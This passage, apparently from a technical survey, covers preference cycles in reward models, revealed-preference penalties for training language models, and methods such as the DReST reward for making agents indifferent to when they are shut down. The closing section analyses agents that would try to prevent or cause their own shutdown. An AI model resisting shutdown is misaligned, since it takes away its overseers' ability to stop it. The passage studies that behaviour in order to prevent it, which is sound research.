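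Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on the unfiltered data and once on the filtered data. They had each version judge answers from seven other systems and measured the share of those answers that belonged to such a group. Averaged over five test sets, this share fell from 64.3% to 50.5% with filtering. Agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 67.1%.

They also dropped 20% of the data at random to check whether a smaller dataset alone would have this effect, and it did not. When each model judged questions from the same source as its training data, the average share was 60% with the full data, 60% after random removal and 47% after filtering.

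These percentages are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, though they look much worse, because the two measures differ. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first, all seven belong to one group and the share is 100%.

The measure also counts some patterns that contain no cycle. Suppose a judge prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, but its verdicts on B against A and on B against A+ depend on which answer is shown first. Yu and colleagues would record one preference and two ties, and the three answers would form a group. If the ties mean indifference, transitivity fails. But if they mean that the judge cannot compare B with the other two, this is the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect. The filter then ranks A+ and B equal, and both above A. It keeps the verdict that favours B over A and drops the conflicting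 one, so the judge's successor learns a preference that the judge did not have.

Evidence from people suggests that most of the discarded verdicts deserved little trust. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *ELSPR*, report that human annotators agreed with each other on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the kept data. The model matched the human verdict on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the kept data. (Two people who choose between two options agree at least half the time on average, so these annotators must have had a further option, or else the figure covers more than two people.)

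But low agreement can also mean that people firmly disagree or cannot compare the answers. Filtering leaves fewer such cases in the training data, so a model trained on that data will be too confident that one answer is better.

Filtering does the most damage when the cycle is real. If a filter drops all the comparisons of C with A from the 90% cycle, the best Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead of B by 2.2 and B ahead of C by 2.2. The model then predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, although people choose C 90% of the time. Its predictions for the other two pairs are exactly right, but the average loss over all three pairs is 1.54. A model trained on the unfiltered data would have predicted 50% on each pair, with an average loss of 0.69.

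*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* takes a less drastic approach, merging several judges' verdicts before removing the cycles that remain. Merging reduces random error and the effect of any single judge's quirks, but it can also create a Condorcet cycle.

### Models that can represent a cycle

Zhang and colleagues propose a General Preference Model that gives each response a list of numbers in place of one score. In the smallest version, A has the pair of numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that A beats B are

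s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B changes only the formula's sign, so the two predictions always add up to 100%. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger versions sum several such terms, and with enough terms the model can reproduce any set of rates.

The formula's two numbers can serve as the coordinates of an arrow from the origin. A then beats B when B's arrow is less than 180° anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows of equal length, 120° apart, therefore form a cycle, and with a suitable length each response beats the next exactly 90% of the time. The network processes each response once, so a thousand responses need 1,000 passes, compared with 499,500 for a model that processes every pair.

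To test it, Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from a dataset that rates responses separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and the Bradley-Terry model between 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry results as close to random guessing, but the highest possible accuracy for that model was 67%, because no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test confirms that the General Preference Model can learn cycles when they exist. It doesn't measure how common cycles are in human preferences, since the experimenters constructed the ones in the test.

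*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* points out that the smallest version cannot represent a cycle of three responses, A, B and C, together with a fourth response, D, that beats all of them. D's arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle anticlockwise from it, and three arrows that form a cycle never fit into a half-circle. Larger versions can represent this case, but for any fixed size there is some longer cycle for which the version cannot represent a response that beats every member.

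The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (cyclic term for A and B)

The cyclic term is a General Preference Model whose arrows all have length 1, which limits the term's size. A high enough score for D therefore outweighs it. In a test on constructed data of this kind, both models first learned that D was best, which brought accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage sooner and finished with higher accuracy.

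On ordinary preference data the differences are much smaller. The same paper trained all three models on 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the average accuracy of the best version of each:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
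| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

Zhang and colleagues had reported larger gains on an earlier version of the benchmark, from 74.9% to 82.3% for the smaller model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for the larger one.

### Training towards an equilibrium

A preference model with cycles gives the policy no best response to aim for. The usual solution is to treat training as a game between two policies. Each answers the same prompt, and the preference model decides which answer wins. The developer looks for the policy with the best worst case:

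maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium of the game. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* credits *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Munos and colleagues, with introducing this approach to language models.

If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the earlier example with the three colours, it would choose blue, the majority's favourite, whereas the Bradley-Terry model chose red. When preferences form a cycle, the policy has to mix responses. For the 90% cycle, it gives each response a third of the time and wins half its games against any opponent, while a policy that always answered A would lose 90% of its games to one that always answered C.

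When the win rates in a cycle are unequal, the equilibrium mixture is less obvious. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, but B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time each. A has the most wins in total, so an ordinary reward model ranks it first. The equilibrium policy chooses A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time. Any policy that chose A more often would lose to one that chose C more often.

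Preferring the policy that wins more often than it loses violates independence as well as transitivity. In the 90% cycle, A beats B, but mixing each of them half and half with C reverses the preference. The mixture containing A wins 90% of the time when A meets B, 10% when A meets C, 10% when C meets B and 50% when C meets itself. These four cases are equally likely, so it wins only 40% of the time overall. The preference still satisfies completeness, because every two policies have a win rate against each other, and continuity, because that rate changes smoothly as the mixtures change.

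In practice developers approach the equilibrium by self-play. At each round the policy's probabilities change according to

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(η · P(y beats π))

where η sets the size of the step. A response that often beats the current policy becomes more likely. Within a single round this is ordinary reward training, since the win rate against a fixed opponent gives each response one number. Cycles affect the result only because the opponent changes from round to round. If the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C wins 60% of its games in the 90% cycle and gains ground. Once C is common, B does best against it.

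The policy can therefore cycle. The convergence theorems in both papers concern the average of the policies from all the rounds, which approaches the equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. They don't guarantee that the last policy, which a developer would normally release, is close to the equilibrium. The experiments in both papers ran for three rounds.

A policy at equilibrium also gives different users different answers to the same question. In the 90% cycle, for every answer a user might receive, there is another that 90% of people prefer. No policy can avoid this, but a developer who trained on scores would probably not know.

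### Whether the gains come from cycles

Zhang and colleagues trained policies by self-play and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' answers with a standard set. The policies trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry scores in all 12 comparisons. But their answers were also longer, in one case averaging 3,249 characters against 1,969, and language model judges tend to favour longer answers. After a correction for length, the policies trained with the General Preference Model did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

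The hybrid model has better results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the policy trained with it won 46.8% of its comparisons, against 40.9% with Bradley-Terry scores and 42.1% with the General Preference Model. It scored 44.75% on AlpacaEval after correction for length. A larger policy with 9 billion parameters scored 52.2% on that test with the hybrid and 48.8% with Bradley-Terry scores.

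These gains may be real without being evidence of cyclic preferences. A benchmark that marks one of four responses as best contains no cycles, and a model that gives each response a single score could get every question right. Something else, such as extra parameters or more stable training, must explain the hybrid's lead there.

The paper's own checks also support this. Removing single components from the 8-billion-parameter hybrid changed its average accuracy by between −0.97 and +0.58 points. The hybrid's lead over the Bradley-Terry model was 0.85 points, which is no larger than the effect of minor design choices.

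The cyclic term also appears to contain part of the ranking. It represents pure cycles only if the arrows average to zero over all responses, but for the small hybrid they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The term therefore gives each response an average advantage or disadvantage against the rest, which is equivalent to an ordinary score. This average is as large as 0.53, and the maximum for a single pair is 1.

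The strongest policies came from a schedule that gave the cyclic part little weight. In round t, training multiplied the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore had zero weight in the first round, and by the third its multiplier was only 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the ranking part.

A direct test would take three responses to the same prompt, collect many labels for each pair, fit both kinds of model to some of the labels, and compare their predictions on the rest. Xing's analysis of the Chatbot Arena votes comes closest to this test. It found only a small misfit, but it compares whole language models rather than single responses.

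## Penalties derived from revealed-preference theorems

The cycle penalties in the last section apply to options that a model compares in pairs. But many decisions, such as planning a grocery order or dividing savings between funds, require a model to choose one combination from the infinitely many that a budget allows. Revealed-preference theorems from economics give the exact conditions under which a finite list of such choices fits some utility function.

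The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using these theorems to evaluate and train language models. A developer invents choice problems, records the model's answers and penalises the model according to how far the answers are from fitting a utility function. Nobody has to judge which answers are good, so the method needs no human labels. It is a case of the losses over several answers that Pres and colleagues describe, with the theorem supplying the consistency function. (Andrews applies the same idea to stated probabilities, where the penalty is the profit that a bettor could lock in against them.)

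### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a model has an income of 10 and makes these two purchases:

| Purchase | Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

In purchase 1, the model could have bought (2, 4) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more of either good. It bought (4, 2) instead, which reveals a strict preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4). Purchase 2 reveals the opposite preference.

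An agent reveals that bundle A is at least as good as B if it bought A when B cost no more, and that A is strictly better if B cost less. These comparisons can form chains. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from A to B, the agent never bought B when A cost less. The two purchases above violate GARP with the shortest possible chain.

Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that three conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

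- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for any purchases s and t, u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t)·(cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t), with both costs at the prices of purchase t.
- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best the agent could afford.

Here u(t) is the utility of purchase t, and λ(t) is the marginal utility of income at that purchase. For the two purchases in the table, the inequalities are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When the inequalities have a solution, many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, so the theorem establishes that such a function exists but doesn't single one out.

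An agent whose preferences are incomplete can also fail this test. Suppose it prefers one bundle to another only when the first has more of one good and no less of the other. Its preferences contain no cycle, and it could make both purchases in the table, because each time it could afford nothing it preferred to the bundle it bought. But under GARP, each purchase counts as a preference over everything cheaper. A penalty for violating GARP therefore pushes a model towards complete preferences as well as transitive ones.

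### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP either holds or fails, but a penalty should distinguish small violations from large ones. Andrews uses the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. The index counts a comparison between A and B only if B cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on A. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the highest e below which no violation remains. In the example, each bundle would have cost 8 when the model spent 10 on the other. The violation disappears at e = 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8 and the penalty, 1 − CCEI, is 0.2.

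The penalty changes gradually as the model shifts its spending towards the cheaper good:

| Bundle at prices 2 and 1 | Bundle at prices 1 and 2 | Cost of the other bundle | CCEI | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (3.5, 3) | (3, 3.5) | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (2.5, 5) | (5, 2.5) | 12.5 | 1 | 0 |

The CCEI also takes little computation. Echenique, Lee and Shum calculate in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that 26 purchases have about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles, but fast algorithms can check GARP without listing them. A developer finds the CCEI by trying different values of e and running one such check for each.

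The CCEI is harder to interpret than to compute. Economists often say that an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that no utility function fits the agent's choices, so it is unclear what the agent could have achieved with less money. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index with a more careful interpretation, which Echenique also prefers to the one about waste. Under this interpretation, there is some utility function for which the agent could never have bought something better than its actual purchase for over 20% less.

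Echenique's other objection, which matters more for training, is that the CCEI depends only on the worst cycle and so ignores how often the agent is inconsistent. In one of his examples, Alice follows the same preferences in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets of preferences every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. If training turned a model like Bob into one like Alice, a penalty based on the CCEI would not fall.

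### Exact ties and the money pump index

The CCEI can also miss a violation completely. Suppose the model again buys (4, 2) at prices 2 and 1, but its purchase at prices 1 and 2 varies slightly:

| Second bundle | Its cost at the first prices | GARP | 1 − CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.30, 3.35) | 9.95 | fails | 0.005 | 0.1025 |
| (3⅓, 3⅓) | 10 | fails | 0 | 0.1 |
| (3.40, 3.30) | 10.10 | holds | 0 | 0 |

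In the middle row, the second bundle would have cost exactly what the model spent on the first. Any reduction in e removes that comparison, so the CCEI is 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews stated in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, that the penalty is zero if and only if some utility function fits the choices, and corrected this in the August version.

The last column shows the money pump index, an alternative from Echenique and colleagues. It is the profit a trader would make, as a share of the agent's spending, by buying each bundle at the prices where it is cheaper and selling it to the agent at the prices the agent accepted. In the original example it is (2 + 2)/20 = 0.2. The index is positive whenever GARP fails, but in this table it drops from 0.1 to 0 as soon as the second bundle moves past the tie.

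Andrews keeps the CCEI and avoids ties by choosing the problems at random. He proves that, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 only when GARP holds, provided the developer draws each set of prices independently from a continuous distribution and any random incomes independently of prices. The model must also spend its whole budget, and each choice may depend only on the prices and income in its own problem. This last condition fails if the model's context includes its earlier answers, as in a continuing conversation. Prices in a prompt also have a limited number of decimals, so ties are rare but still possible.

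### Choices under uncertainty

Choices can satisfy GARP even if the model's beliefs change from one decision to the next. Suppose that a rain claim pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, a dry claim pays 1 if it doesn't, and the model buys these portfolios:

| Income | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

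The two purchases do not violate GARP, because the second portfolio would have cost 80 when the model had only 10 to spend. But a risk-averse buyer takes more rain claims than dry-weather claims at twice the price only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief about the weather fits both purchases.

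Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, prove that purchases satisfy the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU) if and only if they maximise expected utility for some fixed set of probabilities and some concave utility function of money.

The condition follows from how such a buyer spends her last unit of income. For each claim she buys, the probability of the state times the marginal utility of money in it equals the claim's price times the value of extra income in that purchase. Marginal utility never rises with the payoff, so in any pair of payoffs with the larger one first, the ratio of marginal utilities, first over second, is at most 1. When these ratios are multiplied across a list of pairs, the unknown probabilities cancel if every state appears equally often in first and second place, and the unknown values of extra income cancel if every purchase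 does too. The product of the price ratios, first over second, must then be at most 1. In the example the pairs are 4 > 2 and 40 > 20, and the product is (2/1) × (2/1) = 4, which violates the condition.

Andrews turns this into a penalty as before. He counts a pair only if e times the larger payoff still exceeds the smaller, and defines E as the largest e that leaves no violation. Here E is 0.5, so the penalty 1 − E is 0.5. If the model had bought 3.5 rain claims and 3 dry ones in the first purchase, E would be 3/3.5 = 0.86 and the penalty 0.14.

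Some other measures do not improve with this kind of progress. The February version of the paper scaled the price ratios instead of the payoffs, and its index would be 0.5 for both portfolios because it depended only on the order of the payoffs. The measure in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), which is based on the smallest adjustment to beliefs, prices or utility that would make the choices fit, has the same property.

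Expected utility is also a more contentious standard than GARP. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. This implies that they give red and black each less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and a penalty based on SARSEU would train a model not to show it. Andrews notes that some people might want ambiguity aversion in a system that faces real uncertainty, and that Tak and colleagues found it in language models.

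A developer who wants to keep ambiguity aversion can test for a weaker standard, the maxmin model, in which an agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. If it thinks the share of red balls in the second urn is between 30% and 70%, it values either bet there at a 30% chance of winning. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) surveys finite-data tests of this and related models. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most participants' choices fit some utility function, but responded too weakly or irregularly to prices to fit subjective expected utility. The maxmin model explained no more of these choices, so human choices do not settle which standard to use.

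### The procedure for a language model

Andrews's method has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of formal problems, each with its own prices and income.
2. Give the model one role for the whole batch, such as a household buying groceries. Different roles may reasonably have different preferences, so the test should not mix them.
3. Put each problem to the model in several wordings.
4. Compute the penalty from all the answers, and either report it as a test result or add it to the training loss.

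A second model could look for problems that expose violations. But if it uses earlier answers to do so, the prices are no longer independent and the guarantee about ties does not apply.

Different answers to rewordings of the same budget question count against the model only in combination with a choice from another budget. If the model buys (4, 2) under one wording and (2.5, 5) under another, both at prices 2 and 1, GARP holds, because a buyer might be indifferent between the two. If it also buys (2, 4) at prices 1 and 2, that choice conflicts with (4, 2) and violates GARP.

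Published tests show why the third step matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice. The usual wording gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". One variation reversed this to "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves every budget unchanged, and another offered 11 options from the budget line. These are the average CCEIs, with those of people under the usual wording for comparison:

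| Choice | People | GPT-3.5, usual wording | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the usual wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 repetitions satisfied GARP, whereas 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated it. A developer who used only that wording would have found little to penalise.

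Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 with both free answers and multiple choice. The two smaller models were more sensitive to the prompt format. For the choice between risky assets, putting all 25 problems in one prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.953 to 0.841. Assigning a persona had no significant effect on any model's score. But Andrews cites a study by Wen (2025) in which specialised roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance, so more than one role is probably worth testing.

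Both sets of tests used two goods, so they could not test transitivity separately from pairwise consistency. With two goods, any longer cycle of revealed preferences comes with a direct contradiction between two purchases. A separate test of transitivity requires at least three goods.

### What continuity gives an optimiser

With prices fixed, small changes in the bundles change 1 − CCEI only slightly. The same is true of 1 − E as long as all payoffs are positive. For a network that outputs an allocation directly, a developer could compute the gradient of the penalty with respect to the parameters almost everywhere.

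A language model samples its text, so its answers do not vary smoothly with its parameters. A small change in the parameters slightly changes the probabilities of writing "4", "3" or anything else, but it does not turn the answer "4" into "3.99".

The developer can instead minimise the expected penalty, which weights the penalty for each possible set of answers by its probability. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities even if the penalty itself jumps, so the penalty need not be continuous for training. Reinforcement learning can estimate the average's slope from sampled sets of answers and make those with low penalties more likely. A continuous penalty still helps by giving partial credit. A model that moves from (4, 2) and (2, 4) to (3.5, 3) and (3, 3.5) cuts its penalty from 0.2 to 0.05, while a pass-or-fail score would not change.

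Computing the penalty on the model's average answer would restore the slope but measure the wrong thing. Suppose that the model chooses each of these bundles half the time:

| Prices | First possible answer | Second possible answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | (2.5, 5) | (3.25, 3.5) |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | (5, 2.5) | (3.5, 3.25) |

The average bundles satisfy GARP, so the penalty on them is zero. The actual answers violate GARP when the model gives the first answer to both problems, which happens a quarter of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.05.

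The CCEI penalty also has zero gradient wherever the model's choices satisfy GARP, so it does not favor one consistent pattern of choices over another.

### Easy ways to comply

A model that always spends half its income on each of two goods has a CCEI of 1 on any set of budgets, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. It would get this score even if it bought meat for a vegetarian or divided a user's savings without asking what they were for. If the goods are claims that pay out in rain and in dry weather, the model also passes the SARSEU test, because its choices are consistent with maximising expected utility when rain and dry weather are treated as equally likely, whatever the forecast.

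Because a model could pass a revealed-preference test by choosing in a fixed pattern, Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its relative price rose. It did under the usual wording, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.99. This rules out buying the same quantities every time, but not every fixed pattern, since always splitting spending equally between the goods would give a correlation of −1.

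GPT-3.5 responded more strongly to prices than an equal split would, but Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest that its choices depended little on what the goods were. They fitted a utility function with a weight for each good, where 0.5 means that both goods count equally. GPT-3.5's weight was 0.504 for money now over money later, 0.512 for itself over a stranger and 0.501 for meat over tomatoes. People's weights were 0.513, 0.735 and 0.583. The model applied almost the same formula to very different questions, which made its choices highly consistent but may make them poor advice.

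A penalty for inconsistency cannot correct this, because it treats all utility functions alike. Andrews says that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals, and he presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals. The choice among consistent models can have large effects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimates preferences that vary by nearly a factor of four across model families, enough to change which risky portfolios they would choose. If the other training signals provide little information about budget problems, the penalty might push a model towards a simple rule like the equal split, since that is an easy way to reduce the penalty to zero.

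Random choices can also pass when the test is weak. For the two budgets in the first table, a model that picked points at random on each budget line would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine. The test gets harder to pass with more budgets but easier with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of budgets and under mild conditions on prices, the share of random choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. Each violation requires at least one purchase concentrated on goods that are relatively cheap at another set of prices, and random spending over many goods is rarely that concentrated.

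The effect is large at realistic sizes. Using price variation like that in American grocery data, Crawford and Tian find that over 90% of random choices pass GARP with 10 budgets and 9 goods. With 50 budgets, 95% pass at 20 goods. This counts against the hope expressed in the February version of Andrews's paper that GARP would be more restrictive in higher dimensions. The August version refers only to "richer settings". A developer could restore some power by also requiring consistency within groups of goods. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, nearly all random choices pass the ordinary test, but at most 7% pass if the goods must also form six separate groups of four. But that requirement goes beyond rationality, since a sensible buyer's taste for one good may depend on what else is in the basket.

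### What researchers have trained

Andrews proposes his penalties without training a model on them, and Chen and Wang and their colleagues tested models that were already trained. Some evidence that training can improve consistency comes from work on probabilities. Andrews cites work in which fine-tuning on a consistency loss made a language model's predictions more coherent, and other work in which training on forecasting outcomes reduced inconsistencies that it did not directly target.

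The closest experiment on preferences puts GARP into the training data instead of the loss. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, fine-tuned Chronos-2, a time-series model, to forecast what people will buy. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program drew random budget shares and redrew them if the resulting bundle and the earlier ones together violated GARP. By Afriat's theorem, a history that passes fits some utility function, so Aguiar and Kashaev did not have to choose a formula for utility. They then trained a set of added parameters, about 1–2% of the total.

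They tested the model on 154 people from an earlier experiment, only 20 of whom satisfied GARP over all 50 choices. The model saw a person's first 35 choices and predicted up to 15 more. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles:

| Choices predicted | Original Chronos-2 | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
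| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

For the 10-choice forecasts, fine-tuning improved predictions for 121 people and worsened them for 33. Consistent artificial consumers were therefore useful training data even though most real people were inconsistent.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from GARP. The original model had probably been trained on few series in which prices and a fixed budget determine quantities, and it might have learned this relationship from any artificial shopping data. Training another copy on random purchases, without discarding the ones that violate GARP, would separate the two effects, but Aguiar and Kashaev do not report this comparison. They measure the forecasts' accuracy but not whether the forecasts satisfy GARP. To predict inconsistent people's choices accurately, the model would have to predict some violations anyway.

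Aguiar and Kashaev see their method as a complement to a penalty but raise three concerns about Andrews's version. The penalty might affect the optimiser in unexpected ways, the developer has to choose its weight, and a 2022 study found that a person's CCEI depends heavily on the design of the test. GPT-3.5's score changed when the prices were worded differently, which suggests that the last concern applies to language models too.

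It is also not known how the choice of training objective affects compliance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that GARP results for language models vary with the prompt, the model version and the kind of decision. It also reports that no study has tested policies for GARP when they were trained with objectives that relax the Bradley-Terry model, for example by allowing preference cycles.

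## Training an agent to have incomplete preferences

Some researchers deliberately make an agent's preferences incomplete. They train it to have no preference about how long it runs before someone shuts it down, in the hope that it will not resist shutdown.

### Why completeness gets in the way of shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates two results that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved about agents with a shutdown button. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

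The second result depends on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a long run in which its work scores 8 to a long run in which it scores 7. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one of these long runs, as in the small-improvement test. In the other comparison it prefers one of the two lengths, which gives it a reason to influence when it stops. A developer could make the agent indifferent between one long run and one short run, but any change in the quality of the work would end that indifference.

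Ordinary training may produce an agent that avoids shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces optimal behaviour in training. They construct a new situation in which most of those reward functions do not favour shutdown, so the agent will probably avoid it. The conclusion depends on this assumption, and real training may make some of those reward functions more likely to be learned than others.

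Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose dropping completeness. Call everything that happens up to shutdown a trajectory. The agent should have preferences only between same-length trajectories, a condition they abbreviate to POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

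The first part makes the agent work well, and the second is meant to remove its reason to care when it stops.

### Several scores and a unanimity rule

A developer can build incompleteness into a model by giving each option several scores and ranking A at least as high as B only if A does at least as well on every score. Take two scores, for accuracy and kindness:

| Option | Accuracy | Kindness |
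|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| A+ | 7.5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 7 |

A+ beats A, but neither A nor A+ is comparable with B. These preferences are always transitive, like those of a group that ranks two responses only when everyone agrees. If the developer averages each score over a lottery's outcomes, independence holds as well. Continuity, as defined at the start, can fail. For example, (5, 6) is better than (0, 0) and worse than (10, 10), but every mixture of those two has two equal scores, so none is exactly as good as (5, 6).

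Thornley and colleagues cite a converse theorem from 2004 by the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. It shows that any preferences over lotteries that are transitive, satisfy independence and meet a suitable continuity condition come from a unanimity rule of this kind, though the rule may need infinitely many scores.

Two scores are enough to represent POST if the agent prefers one run to another exactly when both scores are higher for it. Suppose the quality of the agent's work ranges from 0 to 10. For short runs, both scores equal quality. For long runs, the first score is quality plus 11 and the second is quality minus 11. A long run therefore always has a higher first score and a lower second score than a short run, so the agent has no preference between them. When two runs have the same length, both scores are higher for the run with higher quality, so the agent prefers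 that run.

Benavoli and colleagues propose scoring obedience to a shutdown instruction separately from the task and giving it absolute priority, so the agent compares options on task performance only when they are equally obedient. These preferences can be complete, but they violate continuity, as other absolute priorities do. The obedience score has to depend on what the person has asked for, which they concede is hard to learn from preference data.

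They also want AI systems to allow for people's incomplete preferences. Someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare may choose differently next time, which makes her look irrational to an assistant that assumes her preferences are complete. The assistant then has less reason to defer to her.

### The DReST reward

Thornley and colleagues impose POST through the reward. The agent does the same task many times in a series of rounds, and in each round it can affect how long it runs. In their experiments it collects coins, and the reward for a coin of value c in round i is

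λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in the series with the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. The greatest total value of coins available at the chosen length is m, so a perfect run earns c/m = 1 in total whether it is short or long. The reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

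Suppose that λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects the best coins for its length. Round one pays 1. In round two the exponent is N − ½:

- If the agent repeats its earlier length, N = 1 and it earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949.
- If it switches, N = 0 and it earns 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054.

An agent that always picks the same length therefore earns 1.949 over the two rounds. An agent that tosses a coin in each round repeats its first choice half the time and earns 2.001 on average.

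An agent that remembered round one could do better still by deliberately switching lengths, for a total of 2.054. It would then have a definite plan about lengths, so training would not teach it to choose at random. To prevent this, the experimenters make the rounds look identical to the agent and give it no record of what it did before. It then has to use the same probabilities every round, so it can vary its length only by choosing at random.

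Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that covers every series of more than one round. Any policy that maximises expected total reward is maximally useful, meaning that it collects the best coins for whatever length it chooses, and maximally neutral, meaning that it chooses every length equally often. The usefulness result is straightforward because the multiplier in front of c/m is always positive, so a larger share of the coins always earns more.

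The second half holds for short series but fails for long ones. If an agent chooses a length with probability p, the expected multiplier for that length in round i is (1 − (1 − λ)p)^(i − 1) · λ^(−(i − 1)/k). With λ = 0.9, two lengths and 64 rounds, always choosing one length earns 18.8, an even split earns 66.9, and a split of 32% to 68% earns 67.6. The uneven split earns more because the rarer length builds up a large multiplier. With 32 rounds, an even split is best. The error matters little in practice, since the uneven split gains only 1%, and the agents that Thornley and colleagues trained for 64 rounds per series still ended up close to an even split.

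### Results in small gridworlds

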